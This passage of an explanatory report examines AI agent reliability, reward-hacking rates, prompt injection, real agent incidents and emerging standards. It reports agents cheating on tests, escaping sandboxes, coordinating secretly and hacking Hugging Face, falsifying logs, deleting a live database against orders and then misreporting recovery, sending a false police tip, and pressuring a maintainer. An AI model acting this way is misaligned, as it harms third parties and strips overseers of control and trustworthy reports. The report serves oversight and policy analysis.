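| Licensing | Higher prices and no happier customers in home improvement; roughly 7% fewer deaths among mothers with licensed midwives | Training prevents serious mistakes that customers can't see |
| Disasters | No good estimate for safety; more innovation after CT scanner accidents | People learn about the accident and its cause |
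| Standards and purchasing rules | No good estimate of their separate effect | Somebody already knows what to write down |

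## How AI agents are built and how reliably they work today

Most companies that use AI agents don't let them work alone for long. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 development teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results come from the 86 respondents whose agents were in production or at the pilot stage. Of the 60 who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% fewer than five.

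### How builders design and test agents

Sixteen of the 20 teams gave their agent a fixed sequence of tasks instead of letting it plan its own. For example, one agent helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but can't change the order. Another agent investigates software faults but can't alter the system, so it writes a report and leaves the repair to an engineer.

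Fourteen teams used a model exactly as the supplier sold it. Extra training can improve results, but a team may have to repeat it whenever the supplier releases a new version. Builders also adapt their prompts and tests to the behavior of one model, so a more capable replacement can break an agent that worked, which stronger steel rarely did to a bridge design. Some teams therefore keep the old model running alongside the new one.

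Human review is the most common way to test agents. Among the 31 respondents who described their methods, 74% had people check the agent's work, 52% had another model grade it, and 42% used fixed rules, with many combining these methods. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with known answers. They instead compared versions of the agent with live users or asked experts for feedback.

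One reason is that many mistakes go unnoticed for a long time. An error by the insurance agent may be noticed only when a patient's approval is late or somebody loses money. Code is an exception because a builder can compile and test it within minutes. The same quick checks let Anthropic's agents write a C compiler largely unsupervised.

In 2025, 38% of builders surveyed named technical performance, which includes reliability, as their biggest development challenge. Only 17% named compliance and 3% governance.

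Pan and colleagues recruited many of their respondents through their own networks and events, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. Models have also improved greatly since 2025, so builders may now allow longer runs, though the difficulty of checking the work has probably changed less.

### What developers disclose about safety

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent general-purpose agents on sale at the end of 2025. Many of these run with less supervision than the ones in the builders' survey. For instance, a user who gives a browser agent a task often has little chance to intervene before it finishes. The index only includes agents with a fair amount of autonomy, so the two studies don't really conflict.

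The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as test results and protective measures. That makes 240 items, and for 135 of them they found nothing public. Some of the details:

| Information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself and not just its model | 4 |
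| Safety tests by a third party | 3 |

When a field is empty, a buyer can't check whether the developer ran the test. The developer may still have run it, since the researchers used only public information and corrections from the companies, few of which sent any. The theory that buyers' suspicion of silent sellers forces them to disclose hasn't held here. Anthropic's Claude Code had public information in all eight categories, while the agents from Moonshot and Manus had it in only one.

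Testing the whole agent is also difficult when several companies supply the parts. When a business builds an agent with HubSpot's tools, the business writes the instructions, HubSpot supplies the software around the model, and OpenAI supplies the model. HubSpot can't foresee every way its customers will use their agents, and the customers can't inspect the model. A safety report on the model alone doesn't cover the tools and permissions, which determine much of the harm an agent can do.

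### Progress on whole projects

Agents have become much more capable since those studies. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. A professional had already completed each project, in a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges compared the agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The researchers kept 230 of the projects private so that models couldn't train on them.

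In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for the previous version and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Much of this improvement presumably came from better models, not from anything agent builders had learned about design.

The index is a hard test because the professionals' work had already gone through several rounds of review, and a second freelancer would probably fall short of it sometimes too. But the index leaves out projects that required talking to the client, which is a large part of many jobs. A client who hires an agent with a 41.3% success rate also still has to work out whether the agent succeeded on their project.

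### How often agents cheat

An agent can also appear to succeed by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. The agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system, or breaks a limit it should have respected, instead of doing the job properly. In July 2026, reward hacking led OpenAI agents to break into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design and gives most of the figures below. The scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished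 without reporting this.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, small differences between scores mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and its upper end is just below Gemini 4 Neon's score. But the gap between the highest and lowest scores is far too large to be chance, so a builder's choice of model matters a lot. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, which avoids the main fault of the old audit system in Gujarat, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

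Gray Swan chose the scenarios, so 0.8% is not the rate at which an agent will cheat in real work. The British government's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its own tests of hacking ability, using a model to read the full record of each run. All five leading models in the tests cheated at least sometimes. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the results as lower bounds because the monitoring model can miss cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* adds that when the institute asked the models about the cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Asking an agent whether it followed the rules is therefore a poor substitute for checking what it did.

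### Why average success isn't reliability

Two refund agents could each handle 90% of cases correctly but fail in different ways. One might always get ordinary refunds right and partial refunds wrong, while the other makes mistakes at random. If each handled the same ordinary refund ten times, the first would be right every time, but the second would have only a 35% chance of getting all ten right (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). The first agent is much easier to use safely, because the shop can send partial refunds to a person.

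*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) borrows four dimensions of reliability from older safety-critical fields. The first is consistency, which is where the two refund agents differ. Robustness is how well an agent copes when conditions change, such as when a tool returns an error. Predictability is whether the agent can recognise when it is likely to fail. The fourth dimension is how bad the failures are. Ten refunds that are each a dollar too small do less harm than one payment of $10,000 to a thief. The paper treats all four as separate from capability, so a more capable model isn't automatically more reliable. A single success rate, like the one in the Remote Labor Index, gives almost no information about any of them.

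### What happens over 100 steps

Small error rates matter more in long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. Its chance of finishing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For ten steps it is about 90%. This may help explain the short runs in the builders' survey, because a person who checks such an agent every ten steps will find something to repair only about one time in ten.

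The calculation changes a lot if the agent can correct itself. Let e be the chance that an attempt at a step is wrong, and c the chance that a check catches the error. The agent redoes the step whenever the check catches something, and the check never rejects correct work. The chance that the step is still wrong at the end is:

e(1 − c) / (1 − ec)

With e at 1%, the results for 100 steps are:

| Errors that the check catches | Chance of 100 correct steps |
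|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

A check that catches nine errors in ten therefore helps about as much as cutting the agent's own error rate from 1% to 0.1%. Agents must already be correcting errors in some similar way during long tasks. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as working for days and testing its own work as it goes. A run that long can easily take 1,000 steps, and an agent with a 1% error rate per step and no correction would complete 1,000 steps without an error about once in 23,000 attempts. Some errors are also harmless, so a run can succeed without every step being correct.

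But correction works only if the agent can detect the error and undo it. A programming agent can run the tests again and change the code. A refund agent can't easily recover money it has sent, so it has to check its decision before paying. The check also has to be likely to catch the errors the agent makes. If an agent misreads the refund policy and then checks its decision against the same misreading, c is close to zero for that error.

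Real errors aren't independent either, and this can help or hurt. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on nine tasks in ten, but only 90.9% on the tenth, which is harder. It still averages 99% per step, but it completes about 81% of 100-step tasks without an error, compared with 37% if errors were independent. However, it almost never completes the hard tasks, and makes about nine errors in each. A builder who can identify those tasks in advance should keep them away from the agent.

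Errors that spread between agents are more worrying. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the reviewer had accepted the work, 94% of them cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that runs hundreds of agents together therefore can't assume that a few failures won't spread, and the error rate of one agent working alone may be much lower than the rate in a team.

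### Prompt injection

Attackers cause some failures deliberately, through methods such as prompt injection. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) defines indirect prompt injection as instructions hidden in content that the agent retrieves, such as a document, a support ticket or a web page. The attacker only has to put the text where the agent will find it and never has to interact with the agent directly.

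Nobody has found an equivalent of the parameterized query for language models, which receive instructions and data in a single stream of text. Developers can label which parts are instructions and train the model to obey only those. This helps a lot, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions that appear in the data.

Better labels wouldn't remove a further difficulty. A database should never act on what a customer types in the address field, but a refund agent is supposed to act on a message such as "My order arrived broken." The agent has to let the text influence its decision only in legitimate ways, and nobody has a precise rule for telling those from illegitimate ones.

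Builders can get part of the protection by dividing the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and plans the steps, while the other reads the untrusted text and may only fill in values such as an order number. The hidden text then can't add a step to the plan, but it can still supply a false value. The method also doesn't suit tasks where the agent must read something before it can choose its next step.

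Current models resist most known attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures from October 2026, which show that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. But an attacker can keep trying. If each indirect attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, 24 attempts would give about even odds of at least one success.

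Tests with a fixed set of attacks can also make an agent look much safer than it is. Claude Code has a mode in which an automatic safety check replaces most requests for the user's permission. Anthropic paid an outside firm to test it against prompt injection, and the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each without a single successful attack. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this particular agent and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries. Both results can be correct, because 720 runs without a successful attack are good evidence about those 72 scenarios but poor evidence about a new attack. A pressure test works well for a water pipe partly because water pressure doesn't adapt to the pipe's weaknesses the way an attacker can adapt to an agent's.

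No supplier seems to have solved prompt injection. *FrontierBreach*, a test by the security company PromptArmor built around realistic business tasks, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider. Buyers also can't infer a model's resistance to injection from its good behaviour in other areas. Faisal notes that in Gray Swan's tests, Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect injection but cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

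For now, it is safest to assume that some prompt injections will succeed, so builders should limit what a compromised agent can do. An agent that reads email from strangers probably shouldn't also be able to send money without approval.

### What builders have already written down

Agent building has more codified knowledge than its reputation as a craft implies:

- Formats for connecting agents to tools. Twenty of the 30 agents in the index support the same one, the Model Context Protocol.
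- Ways to contain failures, such as read-only access, a sealed-off computer for risky work, and human approval before a payment.
- A routine for building tests. Teams in quite different industries told Pan and colleagues that they start with questions and expert-approved answers, collect cases from real use, and have experts review the additions.
- Names and public tests for common failures, including reward hacking and prompt injection.

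Most of this helps builders limit or find failures, but very little of it helps them predict how often an agent will fail, the way the beam tables did for beams.

### Shaw's four marks of engineering

Agent builders clearly meet the first of Shaw's marks, which is making trade-offs under limited time, knowledge and resources. They give up agent autonomy for control, and many accept a wait of several minutes for better work. Half of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed combined several models, sometimes to save money by giving simple tasks to cheaper ones. But builders mostly make these trade-offs by trial and error, as a good craftsman would, so the trade-offs are weak evidence of engineering.

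The second mark is that the best codified knowledge, preferably science, shapes designs. Builders use standard ways of containing failures that come from decades of computer security, but they rely much more on judgement for the agent's own behaviour. In the builders' survey, 79% wrote their prompts by hand, with or without a model's help, and only 9% used software that systematically searches for better prompts. Some had good reasons to ignore research methods, which tended to be expensive and to stop working when the model changed. This suggests that the science isn't yet in a form builders can use.

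Reference material, the third mark, exists but is limited. Suppliers publish guides and reports on their models, and 61% of respondents used a software framework that contains other people's solutions, but 17 of the 20 interviewed teams had built their own systems without one. One team's tests are also rarely useful to another, because each company has its own tools, customers and policies. A builder can't look up how often refund agents fail with a certain model and set of tools.

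Agent building mostly fails the fourth and hardest mark, predicting a product's properties by analysing its design. The 100-step formula looks like the beam calculation, but an agent's builder can't look up e or c the way the beam's designer could look up the strength of steel. The builder has no reliable value for either until the agent has run. Builders can predict the properties that ordinary code enforces. For example, an agent with read-only access won't delete a record, provided the access controls work. But they can't work out from the design how often the agent will misunderstand a record. They have to measure that, and a new version of the model can make the measurement out of date.

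## Agent incidents and the responses to them

Many incidents involving AI agents have served as warnings, but none has been equivalent to the Silver Bridge collapse, which led to a national law within a year. The closest so far was in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, using versions with fewer safeguards than its customers get. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some of them got around both restrictions, set up a shared message board and looked for ways to cheat on the test. On 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.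 Later that month they also took control of part of OpenAI's research network.

The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

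The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they suspected that the scoring system might check how they got them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

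OpenAI had missed several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the system and the tests resumed, but the people in charge of the repair didn't know about the message board, and the agents soon rebuilt it. OpenAI also had software that monitors agents' reasoning, but didn't run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of this software would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

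### Smaller incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three other organisations during security tests. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three hadn't noticed. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and had a real connection. Anthropic later counted four such incidents.

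Anthropic had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and used the police department's form to send a tip falsely claiming to have seen someone in the area. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions banned logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report it.

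All of these happened during tests. The best-known loss in ordinary business use is probably from July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives, and Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit responded by separating its customers' test databases from their live ones.

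Another agent caused harm that is harder to measure. According to Anthropic, after a volunteer who maintains open-source software rejected the agent's code, it published a personal attack on him to change his mind. There must be many more losses that never become public, since a company whose agent pays the wrong people has little reason to announce it.

### What governments did

| Date in 2026 | Response | Legal force |
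|---|---|---|
| 3 September | House bill on agent security | None unless it becomes law |
| 30 September | Senate hearing on rogue agents | None |
| 9 October | Super Intelligence Force's warning to developers | Unclear, since it is not a law or regulation |

The House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would give the federal standards agency NIST a year to write standards for using agents securely, including a requirement for tamper-proof records of what they do. That requirement looks sensible, because METR found that agents had deliberately falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. It also notes that other AI bills had made little progress in this Congress.

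At the Senate hearing, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked Congress to make developers disclose their incident logs. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, asked for a law giving independent researchers the same access as employees while a model is in development. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that the senators also discussed who should pay for the damage. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, had already sent OpenAI 16 questions about the break-in, with answers due on 1 October, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

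The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House group, told developers to report incidents and fix any harm, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects the warning with the false police tip, while *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) connects it with visa applications that another Anthropic model submitted during a test. Both may have played a part. Developers that want to stay on good terms with the White House will probably comply, but they don't face a legal duty with a known penalty.

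### What makes an incident change practice

Judging by the older fields, an incident is most likely to change practice if it has visible victims and a clear cause, if investigators get access to the evidence, and if somebody has the power to act on what they find. The Silver Bridge had all four. The early Therac-25 overdoses had victims, but the maker denied that its machine could be responsible, so clinics went on using it. The agent incidents have a mixed score:

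| Incident | Visible victims | Clear cause | Inquiry with access | Somebody able to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes | Partly | Partly, with OpenAI's consent | Mainly OpenAI |
| Claude's entry into other systems | Partly; two of the first three victims hadn't noticed | Mostly, a wrongly set-up test | Mainly Anthropic's own | Anthropic and its testing partner |
| False police tip | Yes, but little harm | Mostly, a gap in the instructions | Anthropic's own | Anthropic |
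| Deleted database | Yes | Mostly, an agent with access to live data | Replit's own | Replit |

Hugging Face was well placed to draw attention to the attack because it noticed the break-in, understood the technology and had a public voice. A customer who receives the wrong refund from an agent has none of these advantages. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed its own part. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence.

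OpenAI attributes the break-in to four habits: cheating, refusing to give up on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and taking on other agents' goals. It also found that some of this behaviour became more common during training. Its account doesn't fully explain why training had this effect or how to prevent it. Replit could stop its agent from reaching live data without understanding why the agent had ignored an instruction. OpenAI can also build stronger barriers, but agents had already got past the barriers it thought it had.

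METR's inquiry gave better evidence of what the agents did than of whether OpenAI's fixes would work. It did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, or OpenAI's plans for fixing the problem. In July METR had proposed broader investigations. According to The Decoder, these would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies dealt with the cause. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months.

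### Do near-misses breed complacency or reform?

A near-miss can make people more careful, or it can convince them that the danger is tolerable. Sociologists call the second process *normalization of deviance*, and it doesn't require anyone to be reckless. The term comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters after earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until engineers who objected to launching in the cold had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

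*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are drifting in the same way. It blames pressure to release products, false comfort from past success, divisions within companies that stop warnings from reaching the right people, and outside oversight that is losing its independence. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that before the great industrial disasters, people usually knew about the risks but didn't act on them. OpenAI's behaviour from May to early July fits this quite well. Somebody saw the warning signs, but the leaders who responded to the outage didn't know what the signs meant, and the tests went on.

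The changes after July look much more like reform. OpenAI paused part of its training for models it planned to release, moved staff to safety and security, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires monitoring for its more capable models whenever they use tools in this kind of training or testing. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Anthropic set out its own changes on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After the police tip, it cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

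These measures cost money and delay research, so the companies had probably not simply come to accept such failures. But the sightings in May, when no outsider had complained, changed very little. The big changes came after a break-in at another company became public. OpenAI might have acted without the publicity, since its own security alert led it to the agents, but a quieter incident would have put it under less pressure. The repairs may also be incomplete. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

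Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence is also consistent with companies that are learning. They suggest looking at when companies revise their safety policies. Revisions should follow new information about safety if the companies are learning, but follow competitors' moves and loosen the policies if they are drifting. This is a fair test, but it will take several more rounds of revisions to give an answer.

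Investigators of the Quebec collapse had the wreckage and plenty of time to study it, but with AI there may not be time to wait for a serious disaster. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the break-in a major warning shot and possibly the last. Barkett and colleagues also worry that a large enough AI failure might be impossible to recover from, or too obscure for anyone to learn from.

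### How aviation separates reporting from blame

In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 so that airlines could learn from one another's near-misses. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), normally waives the penalty. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

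The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of both the FAA and the industry, investigates aviation accidents and publishes its findings. Courts can't use its conclusions about the probable cause of a crash in a lawsuit for damages, so witnesses have less to fear from helping it. Aviation oversight still fails at times. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification on the FAA's behalf.

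Reporting for AI is much patchier. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and the state will publish only anonymous summaries. But most of the reportable categories involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, so they would almost certainly exclude the false police tip. The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents, which include serious harm to people, property or critical infrastructure. Neither law does much to collect the minor near-misses that make aviation's system useful. Public databases fill some of the gap, but they can include only what somebody has already made public. The OECD's entry *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), for instance, summarises the summer's incidents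 from a news article.

The Force's October warning paired a request for reports with a threat, a combination aviation tries to avoid. The Force may have softened its position since. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software vendor Emergent, reports that the Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents.

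Copying aviation's protection too closely could be a mistake. That protection mainly covers individuals, and pilots already have a strong reason to avoid crashes because they can die in them. An AI company's mistakes often harm other people, so excusing the company from paying for that harm would weaken its reason to take care. It would make more sense to protect employees who report problems, and perhaps to reduce fines for companies that report promptly, while leaving victims free to sue.

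AI has no counterpart to the Safety Board either. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no government agency has both the authority and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. California has since sued OpenAI. The lawsuit could force the company to hand over documents, but finding a technical fault that way would be slow.

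METR's report is unusually open about the problem with investigations that need a company's consent. OpenAI didn't pay for the investigation, but it provided about $400,000 worth of free access to its models and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. The investigators stand by their findings, but they acknowledge that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by the knowledge that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting them in. An investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't have had to consider future access when making those decisions.

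## Standards, certification and outside audits for agents

Even an investigator with a legal right of entry needs something to check a company against. For AI agents, there are four kinds of rules so far, and few of them are binding:

| Kind | Examples | What an adopter has to do | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection protocols | Model Context Protocol, Agent2Agent | Exchange messages in a shared format | Nobody, but a product that gets the format wrong won't connect |
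| Security guidance | NIST's work on agents, OWASP's list of agent risks | Take recommended precautions | Nobody, unless a buyer puts it in a contract |
| Management standards and certificates | ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 | Manage risk through a documented process and, for AIUC-1, have the agent tested | Private certifiers, if customers want a certificate |
| Law | The EU's AI Act | Meet legal requirements for high-risk uses | National authorities, from December 2027 |

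### Connection protocols

Without a shared protocol, each pairing of an agent with a tool needs its own connector, so 10 agents and 50 tools would need 500 connectors. If they all support one protocol, each agent and each tool has to implement it only once, for a total of 60 implementations.

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. Under MCP, the owner of a tool runs a small program called a server. When an agent connects, the server sends it a list of tools, with each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts. A refund tool might need an order number and an amount. The server runs whichever tool the model picks.

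Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from April 2025, lets agents pass work to each other. Each agent publishes a "card" listing what it can do and how to reach it. Another company's agent can then send it a task without seeing its instructions or tools.

Both protocols now belong to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Google handed over Agent2Agent in June 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new part of the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The transfer presumably reassured competitors that Anthropic couldn't change the format to suit itself, but MCP was already succeeding before then. OpenAI had adopted it in March 2025, four months after its release.

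Neither protocol improves an agent's decisions. An agent can follow MCP perfectly and still refund the wrong customer. MCP also exposes agents to prompt injection, because the model reads tool descriptions as text and a malicious server can hide instructions in them.

### Security guidance

OWASP, the group behind the web security list, published a list of the top ten security risks for agentic applications in December 2025. The first risk is that an attacker hijacks the agent's goal, often through prompt injection. Others include misuse of tools, excessive permissions, and failures that spread from one agent to the next. The list is voluntary, like OWASP's first web list, but goal hijacking has no complete fix yet.

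NIST has been working on agent identity. If an agent logs in with an employee's password and sends $5,000 to the wrong account, the records attribute the transfer to the employee. An agent with its own credentials would leave a clearer record, and its owner could limit or cancel its access without affecting the employee's. In February 2026, NIST asked for comments on a project to adapt existing identity standards to agents. The work is still at an early stage. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second in a series of NIST blog posts, set out design principles.

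The government's guidance on rogue agents is further along. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for companies that train or test very capable agents. It recommends that developers restrict agents' network access, where possible to a list of approved addresses, limit communication between agents to intended channels, and expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the developers' security. All of this advice would have been useful to OpenAI before the break-in at Hugging Face.

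The guidance defines a control incident as an agent taking significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks the operator's explicit or implicit limits. The deletion of Jason Lemkin's database seems to count. A refund to a thief after a prompt injection would not count, because the agencies treat the attacker's text as an instruction. That distinction is reasonable for studying agents that go wrong by themselves, but a count of control incidents would leave out one of the main ways business agents can lose money.

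NIST, NSA and CISA also tell companies to score the severity of incidents, but they list severity scores as an area for future work. Until there is a common scale, two companies could rate the same break-in very differently.

Federal guidance on monitoring is stricter than normal practice. It warns companies not to rely only on other AI systems to watch and restrain the models they test, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). METR's president, Chris Painter, had just told Congress that the leading companies rely almost entirely on such systems because there is too much data for people to read.

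### Management standards and certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation has to adopt a policy, assess the risks and the effects on people, assign responsibilities to particular staff, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. A private certifier can then issue a certificate, normally valid for three years with annual checks.

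ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. One certified company could tolerate one wrong refund in every 100 cases, and another only one in 10,000. IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, has a similar limitation, but it requires more work when a failure could kill somebody. Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, well before its models entered other organisations' systems. Certifying a management process was unlikely to reveal that one test environment had a real internet connection.

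AIUC-1 is a standard for agents written by the AI Underwriting Company, a startup that also works on insuring them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the startup and the American accountants' institute. The offering combines AIUC-1 certification with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security controls, and includes new tests of the agent every quarter. Quarterly tests fit the pace of change much better than a three-year certificate. AIUC-1 is too new for anyone to know whether certified agents fail less often than others.

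### The EU's timetable

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and regulates AI mostly according to how it is used. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a shop's refund agent normally isn't. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most will assess their own systems. National authorities can take a system off the market, and fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

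Technical standards are supposed to give "appropriate" a more definite meaning. If a maker follows a European standard that the Commission has formally accepted, the authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline and put no draft out for public comment until October 2025, when they released one on quality management. They then adopted faster procedures, aiming to finish the main standards around the end of 2026.

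Companies complained that they couldn't prepare for rules without the standards, and in 2026 the EU amended the act to give them more time:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have safety rules, such as toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

This was probably sensible, since authorities would have struggled to enforce "appropriate" accuracy consistently without agreed measures. But it means that for more than a year the strongest law on the list will do little about agents in these uses.

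### Why protocols spread faster than safety standards

A company that adopts MCP benefits at once because its agent can use tools that other people have already connected. Adopting a safety standard costs a company money upfront, and much of the benefit goes to customers and strangers who would otherwise have been harmed by its mistakes.

Safety standards also need an agreed measurement, which is harder to get. To test a protocol, a tester sends a message and checks whether the reply has the right format. Suppose a standard instead required a refund agent to make a serious error in fewer than one case in 1,000. A tester would need about 3,000 cases in a row without a serious error to be 95% confident that the agent met the standard, because an agent with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of producing such a run (0.999^3000). People would first have to agree on the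 right answer in all 3,000 cases, and the tester would have to start again whenever the builder changed the model.

Limits on payments, separate logins and tamper-proof records are nearly as easy to check as a message format. Useful standards are likely to cover these long before they cover an agent's judgement.

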